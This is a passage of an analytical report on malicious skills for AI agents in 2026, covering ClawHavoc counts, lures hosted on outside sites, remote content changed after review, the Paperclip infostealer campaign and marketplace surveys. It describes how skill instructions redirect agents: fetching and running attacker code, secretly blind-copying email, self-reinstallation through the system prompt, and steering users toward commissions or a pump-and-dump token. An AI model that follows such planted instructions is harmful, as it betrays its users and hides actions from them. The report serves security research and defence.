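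Between late January and mid-February, security companies published totals for malicious skills on ClawHub, the largest more than eighty times the smallest. OpenSourceMalware kept revising its page, so its first figures now appear only in press reports. TechRadar's *Moltbot is now OpenClaw* gives at least 14 skills, and Toulas (2026), in *Malicious MoltBot skills used to push password-stealing malware*, gives more than 230. The figure from SlowMist, a cryptocurrency security company, comes from Crowdfund Insider's *Regtech SlowMist Exposes Supply Chain Threats in ClawHub’s AI Plugin Ecosystem*.

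| Who counted | Date in 2026 | Malicious skills | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSourceMalware, in TechRadar | Uploads of 27–29 January | At least 14 | The first skills that researchers noticed |
| Koi | About 1 February | 341, of which 335 in ClawHavoc | All 2,857 skills then on ClawHub |
| OpenSourceMalware, in Toulas | 2 February | Over 230 | Packages on ClawHub and GitHub |
| VirusTotal | 2 February | 314 | The skills it had analysed from one publisher, hightower6eu |
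| OpenSourceMalware | 3 February | 386 | Skills from seven publishers |
| Antiy CERT | 5 February | 1,184 | ClawHub's historical repository, with 12 publishers |
| SlowMist, in Crowdfund Insider | 9 February | 472 | Skills flagged by its monitoring system |
| Koi | 16 February | 824 | A repeat scan, of more than 10,700 skills |

The counts differ partly because they were made on different dates. Attackers were uploading hundreds of skills while the companies counted, and honest authors were adding skills too. ClawHub held nearly four times as many skills at Koi's second scan as at its first. Researchers also later found malicious skills they had missed. The first count for 27 to 29 January was 14, according to Secure Blink, a security news site, but OpenSourceMalware's revised page gives 28 for the same three days.

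The companies were also counting different collections. Koi's first figure covers skills available on ClawHub at the start of February. Antiy CERT counted every malicious skill that had ever appeared in the marketplace's historical repository, including those ClawHub had since removed. This can change the totals considerably. For example, VirusTotal tied 314 malicious skills to the account hightower6eu and said the number was still growing, OpenSourceMalware counted 354 a day later, and Antiy CERT found 677 two days after that.

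Antiy CERT's total exceeds OpenSourceMalware's by 798. Additional packages from hightower6eu account for 323 of these. Another 450 come from two accounts that OpenSourceMalware doesn't list, one of which had published 390. All other publishers account for the remaining 25. For one publisher, however, Antiy CERT counts 10 packages and OpenSourceMalware counts 16, so Antiy CERT's figures aren't simply OpenSourceMalware's plus later discoveries. The two companies must have used slightly different definitions of a malicious skill or of a single package.

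OpenSourceMalware's count of 386 skills probably includes some of the first 28, because the breakdown by publisher that adds up to 386 includes the accounts behind the first wave. OpenSourceMalware's page nevertheless describes the 386 as a second group, published from 31 January onwards, so Infobae reports them as additional to the first 28. The count also seems to include at least one skill that the page marks as harmless.

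The standard of proof varied as well. An OpenClaw bot helped with Koi's audit, but a human researcher, Oren Yomtov, validated every finding. VirusTotal relied on its language model's verdicts. Crowdfund Insider describes SlowMist's 472 skills as "affected," and BitDegree's *ClawHub Flooded with Malicious Plugins, SlowMist Issues Warning* calls them high-risk, but neither term means that anyone confirmed the malware. Snyk's process was among the stricter ones. It tuned its detectors to avoid false alarms about popular skills, had people review the results, and confirmed 76 malicious payloads.

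These figures overlap, so adding them together would count some skills more than once. The skill that SlowMist described in detail used the same download server and upload site as ClawHavoc, so SlowMist's 472 must include at least some skills that the other companies had already counted. Koi's 341 skills and Trend Micro's findings are mostly the same skills, but Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, listed them as separate reports in its June 2026 review of the campaign. A reader might therefore take them for separate batches of malware. Trend Micro also mentions more than 2,200 malicious skills on GitHub but doesn't explain how it got that number.

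Even an accurate count of skills would overstate the variety of the attack, because many of the skills were copies. The account hightower6eu published 28 copies of one updating tool, with names that differed only in a few random characters at the end. OpenSourceMalware sorted the account's skills into 13 templates, including "Yahoo Finance", which had at least 26 copies. Some of the copies used likely misspellings of "ClawHub" as names. By Koi's breakdown, fewer than half of the ClawHavoc skills involved cryptocurrency, and the rest posed as helpers for YouTube, Google's office programs, share prices and the like. Press reports such as Infosecurity Magazine's *Hundreds of Malicious Crypto Trading Add-Ons Found in Moltbot/OpenClaw* described the skills as cryptocurrency tools, which fits the first wave but not the full set.

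Koi's first count is the best of these figures for most purposes. It covers the whole marketplace at one moment, a person reviewed each finding, and Koi published the names of all 341 skills so that others could check them. It still isn't exact, since Koi's categories for the 335 ClawHavoc skills add up to 345. Antiy CERT's count is more useful for judging how much the attackers uploaded in total.

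### Published skills and infected machines

Every figure in the table is a number of skills, and none of the companies estimates how many computers the campaign infected. According to Antiy CERT's timeline, malicious skills had infected Windows and Mac users by 30 January, but the company gives no number, cites no case, and labels the appendix containing the timeline as AI-generated.

Download counts are the nearest substitute. OpenSourceMalware attributes almost 7,000 downloads to hightower6eu, including more than 1,000 for the copies of "Yahoo Finance". Antiy CERT found 14,285 downloads for 60 packages from another account. That is about 238 per package, compared with roughly 20 for hightower6eu, and Antiy CERT doesn't explain the difference.

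Downloads don't equal infections in either case. The user or the agent still has to follow the setup step, and on a Mac the user also has to enter a password. Researchers who audit a marketplace also download skills, and one person can download the same skill many times. But the totals leave out anyone who followed the instructions on the web page without installing the skill. The attackers' server probably holds a much better record of the victims, but the companies didn't have access to it.

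It is also unclear how long people were exposed. Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, added a way for users to report skills, and The Hacker News reported that ClawHub would hide any skill that more than three people had flagged. According to Antiy CERT, a GitHub notice on 3 February said the malicious skills had been removed. OpenSourceMalware reported the same day that most were still available in the project's public GitHub repository, and two days later Antiy CERT could still access the 60 packages that had been downloaded 14,285 times. When Trend Micro checked, all 39 skills it had identified were gone from ClawHub, but their code remained in the repository, and similar malicious skills were on SkillsMP and skills.sh. On 23 February, Help Net Security reported that the attackers' server was delivering Atomic Stealer again, this time to people who followed advice in comments under legitimate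 skills.

Most public information about ClawHavoc comes from companies that sell protection against such attacks. Koi's report introduces a free tool for checking skills and ends with an invitation to discuss its commercial product. Trend Micro recommends its own monitoring service, and Antiy CERT announces that its engine now detects the malicious skills. VirusTotal used its report to propose working with OpenClaw, which soon adopted its scanning. These companies benefit from reporting large numbers and new threats, which is a reason to be careful with Trend Micro's argument about agents and with totals published without an explanation of how they were counted. There is much less reason to doubt that the malware was real, because the companies published fingerprints of the files, and competitors who examined the same campaign found the same server, the same label and, in some cases, the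 same files.

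## Attacks after marketplaces began screening

ClawHub began screening skills in early February 2026. It sent each new skill to VirusTotal and showed the result on the skill's page. It also introduced ClawScan, which uses a language model to compare a skill's instructions with what the publisher has declared about it. Attackers adapted within days. Many kept the false prerequisite from ClawHavoc but put less of the attack in the skill itself, and by the summer some were publishing harmless skills and making them harmful later.

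### Moving the lure to an outside website

OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Use External Websites to Hide in Plain Sight* describes 40 skills that sent users to the same website. One ClawHub account published 37 of them, and another published three. The skills offered help with search rankings, coding, Telegram and YouTube, among other things. Their documentation looked ordinary except for one added line, which told users they must first install a command-line tool for OpenClaw and linked to the site. The site presented the tool as official and open source. The tool's installation command was partly encoded, and the encoded part contacted a server that Unit 42 ties to the earlier Atomic Stealer attacks.

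VirusTotal's check passed these skills because they contained no malicious code. OpenSourceMalware calls this an evolution, since earlier skills had carried the encoded command in SKILL.md, where a scanner could recognise it. The change was smaller than that suggests, because the "Yahoo Finance" skill had already sent Mac users to a text-sharing page for their command. But the new website was more convincing than a page of pasted text, and the only part of the attack left on ClawHub was a sentence that a legitimate skill might also contain.

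The 40 skills closely resemble the 39 that Trend Micro tested, which also required a fake command-line tool, so the two companies probably counted many of the same ones. They describe the victim differently. OpenSourceMalware says the skills persuade users to install malware. Snyk, which examined another ClawHub skill whose malware was stored elsewhere, says more explicitly that "the user executes the code, not the agent." Snyk argues that this lets the attacker bypass any isolation the agent has.

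Relying on one website also had a disadvantage for the attackers. By 9 February, Vercel, which hosted the site, had taken it offline, leaving all 40 skills with dead links. Meanwhile, a member of OpenSourceMalware's community found a second imitation site, which offered downloads of OpenClaw itself. These were harmless at the time, but OpenSourceMalware guessed that they wouldn't stay that way.

### Five skills that ClawHub did not block

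Unit 42 studied ClawHub from February to May 2026 and found five harmful skills that people could still download. These skills show what kinds of attack got through, but we can't calculate the rate of harmful skills because Unit 42 doesn't say how many it examined.

Two malicious skills published on 17 May posed as assistants for TradingView, a service that traders use for price charts. According to their instructions, neither would work until the user completed a setup step. That step led to a text-sharing page with an encoded command that downloaded a macOS infostealer called cluw. The infostealer and its server were new, but the rest followed the pattern of ClawHavoc, the best-known attack on ClawHub, almost exactly. ClawHub's automated audit had given one of the skills a "Pass" and the other no verdict, although more than 300 known malicious skills had already used the same pattern.

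Unit 42 is inconsistent about who was supposed to run the command. It writes that the skills were blocked until the user acted, but also that the agent had to run the command before the skill could continue. The page gave instructions for finding and opening the Mac's Terminal with a keyboard shortcut. An agent with a shell doesn't need those instructions, so its author seems to have written at least that page for a human.

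A third skill, omnicogg, delivered Atomic Stealer from the old ClawHavoc server. Its author built it so that automated checks were likely to skip the harmful part, and VirusTotal rated it clean. The security company JFrog had publicly identified the skill in March, so removing it didn't require better detection, but it was still available in mid-May.

The last two skills contained no malware. One, money-radar, advised people in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore on foreign banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges. Its instructions required the agent to fetch a list of about 60 products from an outside website before answering any question, and always to use the links in that list, which earned the publisher a commission. Comparison websites also earn commissions, but their visitors know they are reading a website, whereas money-radar's recommendations came from the user's own assistant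 as though they were expert analysis.

The other, letssendit, used agents as investors. Its instructions led them to pay cryptocurrency into a wallet the operator controlled. Once enough agents had joined, the operator could buy a new token called SENDIT at the lowest price, before any went to the agents, and then launch it publicly. Outside buyers might mistake the agents' activity for real demand and push up the price, and the operator could then sell. Unit 42 calls this a documented case of a pump-and-dump scheme, but its evidence is the scheme's design. It does not report how many agents took part, how much money was involved, or any losses.

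Antivirus engines can do little about either skill because there is no harmful program to recognise, and an agent may legitimately fetch a product list or make a payment. The skills are harmful because the agent serves the interests of someone other than its user, which a reviewer can judge only by working out who profits.

OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. On 1 June ClawHub announced that NVIDIA, the chip company, would also help screen skills.

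### How a skill can change after its review

The publisher of the money-radar skill could also change its product list at any time, and every agent with the skill would use the new list from then on. This matters well beyond commissions, because ClawHub would have no new version to check.

The same is true of any skill that depends on remote content, such as the transcription skill whose converter address changed owners. The reviewer made no mistake in approving that skill, and scanning its folder again wouldn't help because no file in it has changed.

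Security engineers call this a gap between time of check and time of use. Software had such gaps long before agents, but skills widen them because text can become part of an agent's instructions as soon as the agent reads it.

The skill's own files can change too. SafeDep's *Agent Skills Threat Model* lists the takeover of a popular skill's repository, for instance through a stolen or abandoned account. It also lists scripts that install the latest version of a package that an attacker controls. A marketplace can deal with altered files by scanning every new version, if it notices the update. It doesn't get a new version to scan when an outside page changes, because the page's owner submits nothing to the marketplace.

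### AIR's test, June 2026

AIR, a security company, tested this gap with a harmless skill and published the results on 22 June 2026. The skill, brand-landingpage, offered to build a web page for the user's brand with Google's design tool, Stitch. It needed Stitch's software kit and linked to installation instructions at an address that contained the name Stitch but belonged to AIR. At first, the link led to Google's genuine documentation.

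To make the skill look reputable, AIR then submitted it to a GitHub repository with 156 skills and about 36,000 stars. It was accepted after a few days, and anyone who looked it up then saw those stars. AIR also ran an Instagram advertisement aimed at marketers, salespeople and designers, who are less likely than programmers to read a SKILL.md. After many people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page behind the link with instructions for the agent to download and run a script. The script only sent the user's email address to AIR.

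Three months later, Johannes Hoppe, who writes for the training and consulting firm Agentic.Schule, checked this account against what was left on GitHub. For *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (2026), he examined the submission, the repository's review of it and the skill file, which was still there on 23 September. He found no malicious line in the file. In its opening phase, the agent has to consult the documentation, treat it as authoritative, install the kit if it is missing, and avoid giving the user technical details. Hoppe observes that a competent author would write much the same for new and changing software. Only the documentation address, at the end of the file, is wrong, as in the converter example, and most users of a design tool don't know where Google keeps its documentation.

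Gen Agent Trust Hub's *brand-landingpage* (2026), an independent automated audit on the marketplace skills.sh dated 23 April, rates the skill safe. It mentions the outside documentation, but mistakes AIR's address for the vendor's and describes the installation as standard procedure. A second Gen Agent Trust Hub audit, dated 2 May, gives the same rating to the copy in the repository that had accepted the skill. Both audits consider whether someone could inject instructions into the skill's work, but they identify the user's own answers about the brand as the risk and don't name the documentation page, which was the only text a stranger controlled.

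If AIR's account of the timing is right, the page was probably still harmless on those dates. In that case, the audits were right that the skill did nothing harmful but wrong about who owned the address. Hoppe's claim that the usual scanners could not possibly have caught the attack holds for the malicious version of the page, which didn't exist yet, but a scanner could have compared the address with Google's.

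Another check raised more concern about a very similar skill. ClawHub's *ClawScan security* (2026) reports on "Brand Frontend", which also interviews the user and builds a page with Stitch. On 19 April, ClawScan rated it suspicious with medium confidence, partly because it might install the kit from an unspecified source, and advised users to verify that source first. AIR is not known to have published this skill, and the warning would apply equally to an honest author who had left out the source.

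The evidence for the different parts of AIR's story varies a good deal:

| Claim | Who supports it |
|---|---|
| A well-known repository accepted the skill | AIR, and Hoppe from the records on GitHub |
| The file contains no harmful code and links to an imitation address | AIR, and Hoppe from the file itself |
| Automated checks rated the skill safe | AIR for all the scanners it tried, and Gen Agent Trust Hub's two published audits for its own |
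| Preparing the test took less than an hour | AIR only |
| About 26,000 agents ran the script, some of them on corporate accounts | AIR only |
| AIR could have taken full control of those agents | AIR only |

According to The Hacker News (2026), AIR reached the figure of 26,000 agents by counting the email addresses that its script sent back. This count covers agents that had downloaded and run a stranger's code, which makes it much better evidence than a count of installs. If confirmed, it would also be the first large body of evidence that agents in ordinary use carry out such steps themselves, which none of the reports on ClawHavoc could show. But only AIR has the addresses, and the published accounts don't make clear whether AIR counted one agent or several when the same person ran the skill more than once. AIR's report ends by promoting a managed marketplace for skills that AIR was about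 to launch.

The day after AIR's report, Constantin (2026) wrote in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* that the skill had "reportedly" reached 26,000 agents. *Partnering with Air*, an announcement by AIR investor Sequoia Capital, gives the same figure without that qualifier.

### Addresses that anyone could buy

AIR owned its imitation address from the start, but an attacker can also exploit an honest skill by registering a lapsed address it depends on. Sequoia Capital describes a later AIR project, SkillJacking, in which AIR found 925 live skills that drew software or instructions from dead links. AIR registered the addresses these skills used and, in Sequoia's words, "took control of the roughly 134,000 agents that had installed them".

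Whoever owns such an address can decide what the skill fetches, but this affects an agent only if the agent uses the skill and follows its instructions. The count of 925 skills is the more useful figure because it suggests that forgotten renewals are common.

SiliconANGLE reports that AIR, in a broader count, found more than 17,800 public add-ons for AI systems that drew instructions from unverified outside sources. These add-ons had 6.7 million installations. Most of the sources may be honest, and the count measures how many add-ons could change in this way, not how many have.

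The brand-landingpage skill's file on GitHub still names an address that AIR controls. If the company lets the registration lapse, the next owner will be able to choose what the address serves to every agent that still uses the skill.

AIR's most recent claim concerns updates instead of links. *Plugin4Shell*, which AIR had published by September 2026, describes a flaw in Claude Code, Codex, Copilot and Gemini that let an attacker replace a trusted plugin (a bundle of extensions for a coding agent) with a malicious one. The agent would install the replacement automatically, even if the user had tied the plugin to the fingerprint of a particular version. AIR says that marketplaces can't fix this and that users have to update their agents. It says its own researchers discovered the flaw and does not claim that attackers had used it.

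### Skills that turned malicious on skills.sh

Real attackers used the same delay in July 2026. *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, by Zenity Labs, a company that sells security for agents, reconstructs a campaign against users of two popular AI tools, Paperclip and Browser Use. Its dates come from GitHub, skills.sh and archived web pages, so the order of events is unusually clear.

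On 2 July somebody with a new GitHub account registered a web address and a GitHub organisation with names very close to Paperclip's, and copied the whole project there, including its set of useful skills. The skills appeared on skills.sh on 5 July, unchanged, so anyone who reviewed their text that day would have been reading the work of Paperclip's real developers.

On 6 July, the attacker added malicious code to the surrounding program but did not yet change the skills' setup documents. On 11 July, the attacker put the same new setup document in seven folders of the copy. In it, the attacker told the agent that this copy was the only supported way to install Paperclip and warned it not to use the genuine package. The document also contained instructions to fetch a program from the attacker's server, run it and then delete it. The skills reached eighth place on the marketplace's daily list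 of popular skills that same day.

The main file of each skill described ordinary work. The agent opened the setup document only if it had to install or start Paperclip, which is how progressive disclosure is meant to work. Some of the skills contained no harmful instructions but referred the agent to another skill that did. A user who read the file for their task could easily have found nothing wrong.

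The downloaded program was a small infostealer for developers' machines. On a Mac or Linux computer, it looked in 127 places for keys to remote servers, passwords for cloud services and databases, and the settings files of projects and AI coding tools. It sent what it found to the attacker in one message. ClawHavoc's Mac malware had needed a person to type a password into a fake window. Zenity Labs describes no such window for this program, which searched files that programs started by the user can normally read. An agent that followed the setup document could therefore complete the theft without its user's help.

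Zenity Labs ran the skills with a live agent on an isolated machine and recorded them delivering the program and collecting credentials. The campaign's instructions were also plainly written for agents. They explain when an agent should load the setup document and how it should treat links from a user. The ClawHavoc skills had lacked this kind of evidence. At least some attackers were now writing for agents, as Trend Micro had argued in February on weaker evidence.

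The attacker also published Python packages on PyPI, an older method. Researchers spotted one in under two hours and another, a week later, within an hour. The malicious skills stayed online for about three weeks, from 11 July until 2 August. This shows how far the defences around skills lagged behind those around packages, even against the same attacker in the same month, though the comparison isn't entirely fair because the packages contained the infostealer and the skills contained only directions to it.

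Zenity Labs noticed the skills late on 1 August while preparing a conference talk. Vercel, which runs skills.sh, and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed them within 12 hours of Zenity's report. Copies may remain in other repositories and on users' machines.

### Why 1.7 million installs are not 1.7 million victims

By 2 August, the counters on skills.sh showed more than 1.7 million installs of the Paperclip copies. Zenity Labs repeatedly says that these are not individual users and that it doesn't know how many victims there were. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* puts the figure next to the word "victims" in its headline, but the article explains that Zenity could not count them. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* reports Zenity's caveat more carefully.

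The total is the sum of the installation counters for several skills. The skills were in one repository and referred to one another, so a person who wanted one had good reason to install the others. Individual counters stood at nearly 300,000. On 11 July the marketplace's list showed six of the skills, and six counters of that size add up to roughly 1.7 million. If everyone installed the full set, the total would represent fewer than 300,000 installations of it. This still wouldn't be a count of people, because a company's automated build system may reinstall the set every day.

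The install counts may also be inflated. One of the skills showed 2,264 installs on 5 July, when the GitHub account behind it had been publicly active for only three days. That is a lot for an unknown copy of somebody else's project. The attacker had a reason to inflate the counts, since popular skills attract more users, but Zenity Labs offers no evidence that this happened.

A theft also required more than an install. Someone who installed the skills before 11 July received clean documents, and would have received the harmful one only with a later update. After that date, the agent still had to open the setup document and follow it, which it might never have needed to do if the user already had the genuine Paperclip running. Other parts of the campaign could start the infostealer without the setup document, but only if the user installed or ran the attacker's version of the software.

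The number of thefts could therefore be a tiny fraction of 1.7 million, and the published evidence doesn't establish a useful minimum. Zenity Labs advises treating a machine as compromised if the malicious program ran on it, and investigating if the skill was only installed.

The company's wider findings have similar gaps. In a statement released at the Black Hat security conference on 6 August, Zenity (2026) reported dozens of malicious skills in public marketplaces. More than 30% of the dangerous ones made Claude Code or OpenClaw download files from an attacker's server and run them. Zenity gives no exact total, so it is unclear how many skills did this. One malicious skill was installed more than 250,000 times over several months. This appears to be a separate case from the Paperclip copies, which had been online for only four weeks. Zenity doesn't say how that skill affected its users.

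Two of its examples did a kind of harm that the earlier campaigns did not, by changing how the agent behaved later. One skill told the agent to add an instruction to its own system prompt to reinstall the skill if anyone deleted it. Another replaced the tool that Claude uses to write new skills with itself, without telling the user. Deleting either skill might therefore not have been enough to get rid of it.

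### Reports without a named victim

A case from June 2026 comes closest to a report of agents deceived in real use. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a paper on detecting malicious skills, cites a notice from CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the European Union's institutions. The notice concerned an OpenClaw skill called "DeepSeek-Claw", after the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. According to the paper, the skill tricked developers and AI agents into running malicious installation steps.

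The inclusion of AI agents matters because most reports from February describe only people. But the evidence for it is a single sentence in a paper about something else, and CERT-EU was itself summarising the incident. Ou and colleagues don't say how many machines were infected or how anyone established that an agent, and not its user, had run the steps. They treat the case as separate from ClawHavoc.

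In the latest count, from November, researchers at the security company Acronis identified more than 575 malicious skills that posed as utilities, according to Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS*. The skills delivered trojans, infostealers and programs that mine cryptocurrency at the victim's expense. Mining software earns attackers money even from computers with nothing worth stealing. It is a change from ClawHavoc, whose known payloads stole data or gave the attacker control of the machine.

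Help Net Security doesn't say when Acronis found the 575 skills or how it confirmed they were malicious, and the total is smaller than several published in February. Some or most of the skills may be ClawHavoc skills that other companies had counted nine months earlier, so readers can't tell from the figure whether attacks increased during the year.

None of these reports, from February to November, names a person or an organisation that lost data or money through a malicious skill. That is weak evidence that nobody did. Infostealers work quietly, and the Paperclip campaign's program deleted itself when it finished, so someone whose cloud account is broken into weeks later may have no reason to suspect a skill. Companies that do trace a theft often don't disclose it, and the firms that wrote the reports examined skills and servers, which hold few traces of victims.

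## How common malicious skills are

Surveys of whole marketplaces have found that between 0.16% and about 12% of skills are malicious. Studies that count "risky" or "suspicious" skills report figures as high as 38%. The estimates differ mostly because the surveys counted different things at different times.

### From 98,380 skills to 157

The most careful survey is by Liu and colleagues, who collected 98,380 entries from the indexes skills.rest and SkillsMP in January 2026. They call a skill malicious if it does something on a list of harmful acts, such as stealing credentials or secretly sending data out, and its design suggests the harm is deliberate rather than a bug. Their three filters left 157 skills, or 0.16% of the entries.

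The first filter examined only text. The researchers defined 14 patterns based on documented attacks, such as code that collects keys or downloads a script and immediately runs it, and searched every SKILL.md and script for them. Fixed patterns work badly on prose, so the researchers also used a language model, GPT-5.2, to check the instructions for attempts to override the user, hidden text and pressure on the agent to act unsafely. This filter flagged 4,287 skills (4.4%) and passed the other 94,093 as probably harmless.

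The first filter may miss a calmly worded false prerequisite that links to an outside website, a method that 40 skills on ClawHub used a few weeks later. The researchers didn't estimate how many malicious skills the filter missed. They checked 150 of the unflagged skills by hand for a test set, but that is far too few to produce an estimate. If one in 500 of the unflagged skills were malicious, there would be about 190 of them, more than the survey found in total, and a sample of 150 would probably contain none.

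For the second filter, the researchers ran the 4,287 flagged skills in isolated Linux containers for up to 60 seconds per run. They planted fake keys and recorded network connections, system calls and file changes. They tried each skill three to five times with different inputs, some written by GPT-5.2. In 762 cases they saw at least one warning sign, such as a fake key leaving the machine, a connection to an undocumented server or an attempt to gain administrator rights.

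This test misses a program that waits for a certain date, or that acts only on a company's real servers. It also misses much of what ClawHavoc did. That campaign's payloads were Windows and macOS programs, which can't run in a Linux container, and its setup steps often needed a person to carry them out. The paper also doesn't name an agent that read the skills' instructions inside the containers, which is odd because most of the weaknesses it describes were in the instructions.

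For the third filter, two of the researchers separately reviewed all 762 skills, reading the logs and the suspicious code and comparing each skill's behaviour with its documentation. They confirmed a skill as malicious only if both rated it at least probably malicious. This excluded 605 skills, mostly legitimate tools whose work looks alarming, such as password managers and programs for testing a network's defences. The same two people had written the patterns for the first filter, so their review wasn't a fully independent check on it.

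### How many the filters missed

To measure what they had missed, the researchers re-examined a random tenth (413) of the 4,130 skills that the first filter had flagged but they hadn't confirmed. They classed 4.9% as legitimate security tools and 1.9% as attacks that unfold over several sessions. They say the remaining 93.2% contained triggers that hadn't gone off within the 60 seconds. In an appendix, they call this group dormant malware.

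If that is right, the headline rate of 0.16% is far too low. Scaling it up to all 4,130 skills would give about 3,850 pieces of dormant malware and a rate of about 4.2%. About 95% of the skills the first filter flagged would be malicious, so a simple pattern search would be an excellent detector.

But the paper argues the opposite in its case for running the skills, which is that patterns can't separate malicious code from normal practice. A program that reads a key from the computer's settings, for example, may only be logging in to a service its user pays for. The reviewers looked at the 605 skills that had shown a warning sign but weren't confirmed as malicious, and found mostly harmless tools. It is hard to see why skills that had shown no sign should be so much worse. In many cases, "dormant" probably means that some part of the code didn't run in the test, which is true of a lot of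 harmless software.

The 0.16% is therefore a minimum, as the researchers say. Adding the multi-session attacks, an estimated 78 or so skills across the whole group, raises it to 0.24%. The true rate on the two indexes is probably higher than that, but the re-examined sample is poor evidence that it reaches 4%.

False alarms are a smaller worry. The paper reports that 99.6% of its positive verdicts are correct, but the test was easy because it left out innocent skills that look suspicious. Its malicious examples came from the 157 skills already confirmed as malicious, and its harmless ones came from skills that the first filter had cleared. The maintainers of the indexes later removed all 157 skills, which is somewhat better evidence, though maintainers have little reason to dispute a malware report.

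The denominator, 98,380, is also uncertain. It is the sum of the two indexes' listings, so a skill that appears in both seems to count twice.

### What the 157 skills contained

A single actor published 85 of the 157 skills (54.1%). Each posed as a tool for a different brand, across 15 industries including finance and health care. They all shared 26 identical lines of text, including a promise never to transmit the user's credentials. Their instructions fetched a script from the actor's server and ran it.

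Without this actor's 85 skills, the survey's rate falls to 0.07%. SkillsMP had more than twice the rate of skills.rest, 0.19% against 0.08%, but the paper's label for the actor suggests that all 85 skills were on SkillsMP. If so, the rate there without them is 0.07%, about the same as on skills.rest. A single prolific publisher can double a marketplace's rate, as hightower6eu did on ClawHub in the same weeks.

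The reviewers labelled 632 separate weaknesses in the 157 skills, about four in each. They found 532 of these (84.2%) in SKILL.md and only 8.5% in scripts, with the rest in settings and other files. A single template doesn't explain this result, even though the same actor accounts for 370 of the 632 weaknesses. Only 100 weaknesses were outside SKILL.md, so even if all 100 belonged to other publishers, 62% of those publishers' weaknesses would still have been in SKILL.md.

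By the paper's count, 209 of the 632 weaknesses were of the kinds aimed at the agent's instructions, so at least 323 of the 532 in SKILL.md must have been something else, such as a command or a piece of code written into the documentation. The concentration in SKILL.md therefore doesn't show that most of the attacks worked by manipulating the model. The most common technique was downloading and running outside code, with 159 cases (25.2%), followed by steering the agent's behaviour with 119 and collecting credentials with 112. A tool that inspects only script files would miss most of these weaknesses, but a tool can find a download command in a text file without recognising attempts to persuade the agent.

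In 115 of the skills, the reviewers found at least one capability that nobody could have guessed from the public description, most often a connection to an undisclosed server. Liu and colleagues conclude that comparing a skill's documentation with its behaviour is the best single way to detect malicious skills, because honest developers have no reason to hide what their software does. They may be right, but plenty of legitimate software is badly documented, and they didn't measure how often legitimate skills have undocumented features.

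### Data thieves and agent hijackers

Liu and colleagues divide the attackers into data thieves, who run outside code to steal credentials, and agent hijackers, who use instructions to change the agent's priorities. One email skill, for example, contained instructions to blind-copy certain messages to the attacker without asking or telling the user. A skill for the chat service Slack prohibited the agent from using its tool for asking the user questions.

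The evidence for two distinct types is statistical. Of the 118 skills that downloaded and ran outside code, 8 also told the agent to override other instructions. Of the 39 that didn't, 16 did so. The odds ratio measures how strongly two features go together, and a value of 1 means that they are unrelated. Here it is

(8 × 23) / (110 × 16) ≈ 0.1

where 23 is the number of skills with neither feature, 110 the number with only the download and 16 the number with only the override. The two techniques therefore seem to avoid each other.

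However, the actor with 85 skills accounts for much of this contrast. At least 83 of those skills downloaded and ran code, but the paper doesn't specify whether any contained an override. If none did, about a quarter of the other actors' skills that downloaded code also had an override, compared with about two-fifths of those that didn't. Only 72 skills remain in that comparison, so the difference could be chance. This makes it less certain that attackers form two separate groups, but the distinction is still useful to defenders because a monitor that looks for strange programs won't detect an agent copying someone into an email.

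Some of the 157 skills may not have come from attackers. One was a near-exact copy of a legitimate presentation skill, with three added lines that ran a false backup script like the one in Schmotz and colleagues' experiments of October 2025. It was named "Full Upload Injected PPTX", a name an attacker is unlikely to have chosen. It may well be the researchers' test material, or somebody's reconstruction of it, which SkillsMP found on GitHub and listed. The skill can still be called malicious because it would have harmed anyone who used it, but it isn't evidence that someone committed a crime.

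The security company ESET found a group of "debugging helper" skills whose purpose was less clear. They tried to open reverse shells, but only to addresses on the local network, which looked more like a lab test than an attack. But they also downloaded scripts that led to a cryptocurrency miner and the theft of keys for remote servers.

### Risky, suspicious and malicious

The highest published rates come from studies that didn't try to establish whether skills were malicious. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) classified 26.1% of 31,132 skills as potentially risky, more than 160 times the rate in the later survey of 98,380 skills by a team with several of the same members. The earlier study used fixed patterns and a language model to examine the skills. As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, this method couldn't tell an attack from a developer's mistake or check whether the suspicious code ever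 ran.

In Snyk's survey of ClawHub, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that 534 of 3,984 skills (13.4%) had at least one critical problem, which they define as signs of prompt injection, malicious code or a suspicious download. They found a flaw of any severity in 36.82% of skills, but that figure includes skills with a key carelessly left in the text and skills that read web pages written by strangers, which a news skill has to do. Human reviewers confirmed malicious payloads in only 76 skills (1.9%).

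The marketplace's own data show the widest gap between skills rated malicious and skills rated suspicious. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), by Koc, Erichsen and colleagues at the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, gives the results of automated checks on 67,453 skills that were public on ClawHub on 31 May. The checks rated 206 of them malicious (0.3%) and 25,504 suspicious (37.8%). Three-quarters of the suspicious skills had a warning from NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which assesses what a skill's instructions would allow an agent to do. Koc and colleagues describe these warnings as advice, not accusations. A warning often means only that the skill could do a lot of damage if something went wrong.

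The line between malicious and legitimate skills is not always clear. *ClawdPwned*, a workshop paper, audited 2,556 ClawHub skills against a standard list of security risks for language models and judged 49 (1.9%) likely malicious. One of these, "buy-anything", collects full credit card details and makes purchases by itself. An honest shopping assistant might do the same, so whether the skill is malicious depends on where it sends the card details. Another uses several accounts to manipulate votes on Reddit and takes steps to avoid detection. It harms other Reddit users, but may do what the person who installed it wanted.

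The paper also reports that 92.4% of the malicious skills disclosed sensitive information. That figure can't be a share of the 49 skills, since 45 would be 91.8% and 46 would be 93.9%, so the percentages must describe some other set.

### Why the rates differ

The table compares the surveys. The last column shows how many skills the same survey flagged using a looser test. The ESET figures come from Help Net Security's *Thousands of malicious AI skills found capable of stealing data, running malware* (2026).

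| Survey | Where and when (2026) | Skills examined | Malicious | Flagged on a looser test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | skills.rest and SkillsMP, January | 98,380 | 157 (0.16%) | 4,287 (4.4%) |
| Koi | ClawHub, about 1 February | 2,857 | 341 (11.9%) | None given |
| *ClawdPwned* | ClawHub, probably early February | 2,556 | 49 (1.9%) | None given |
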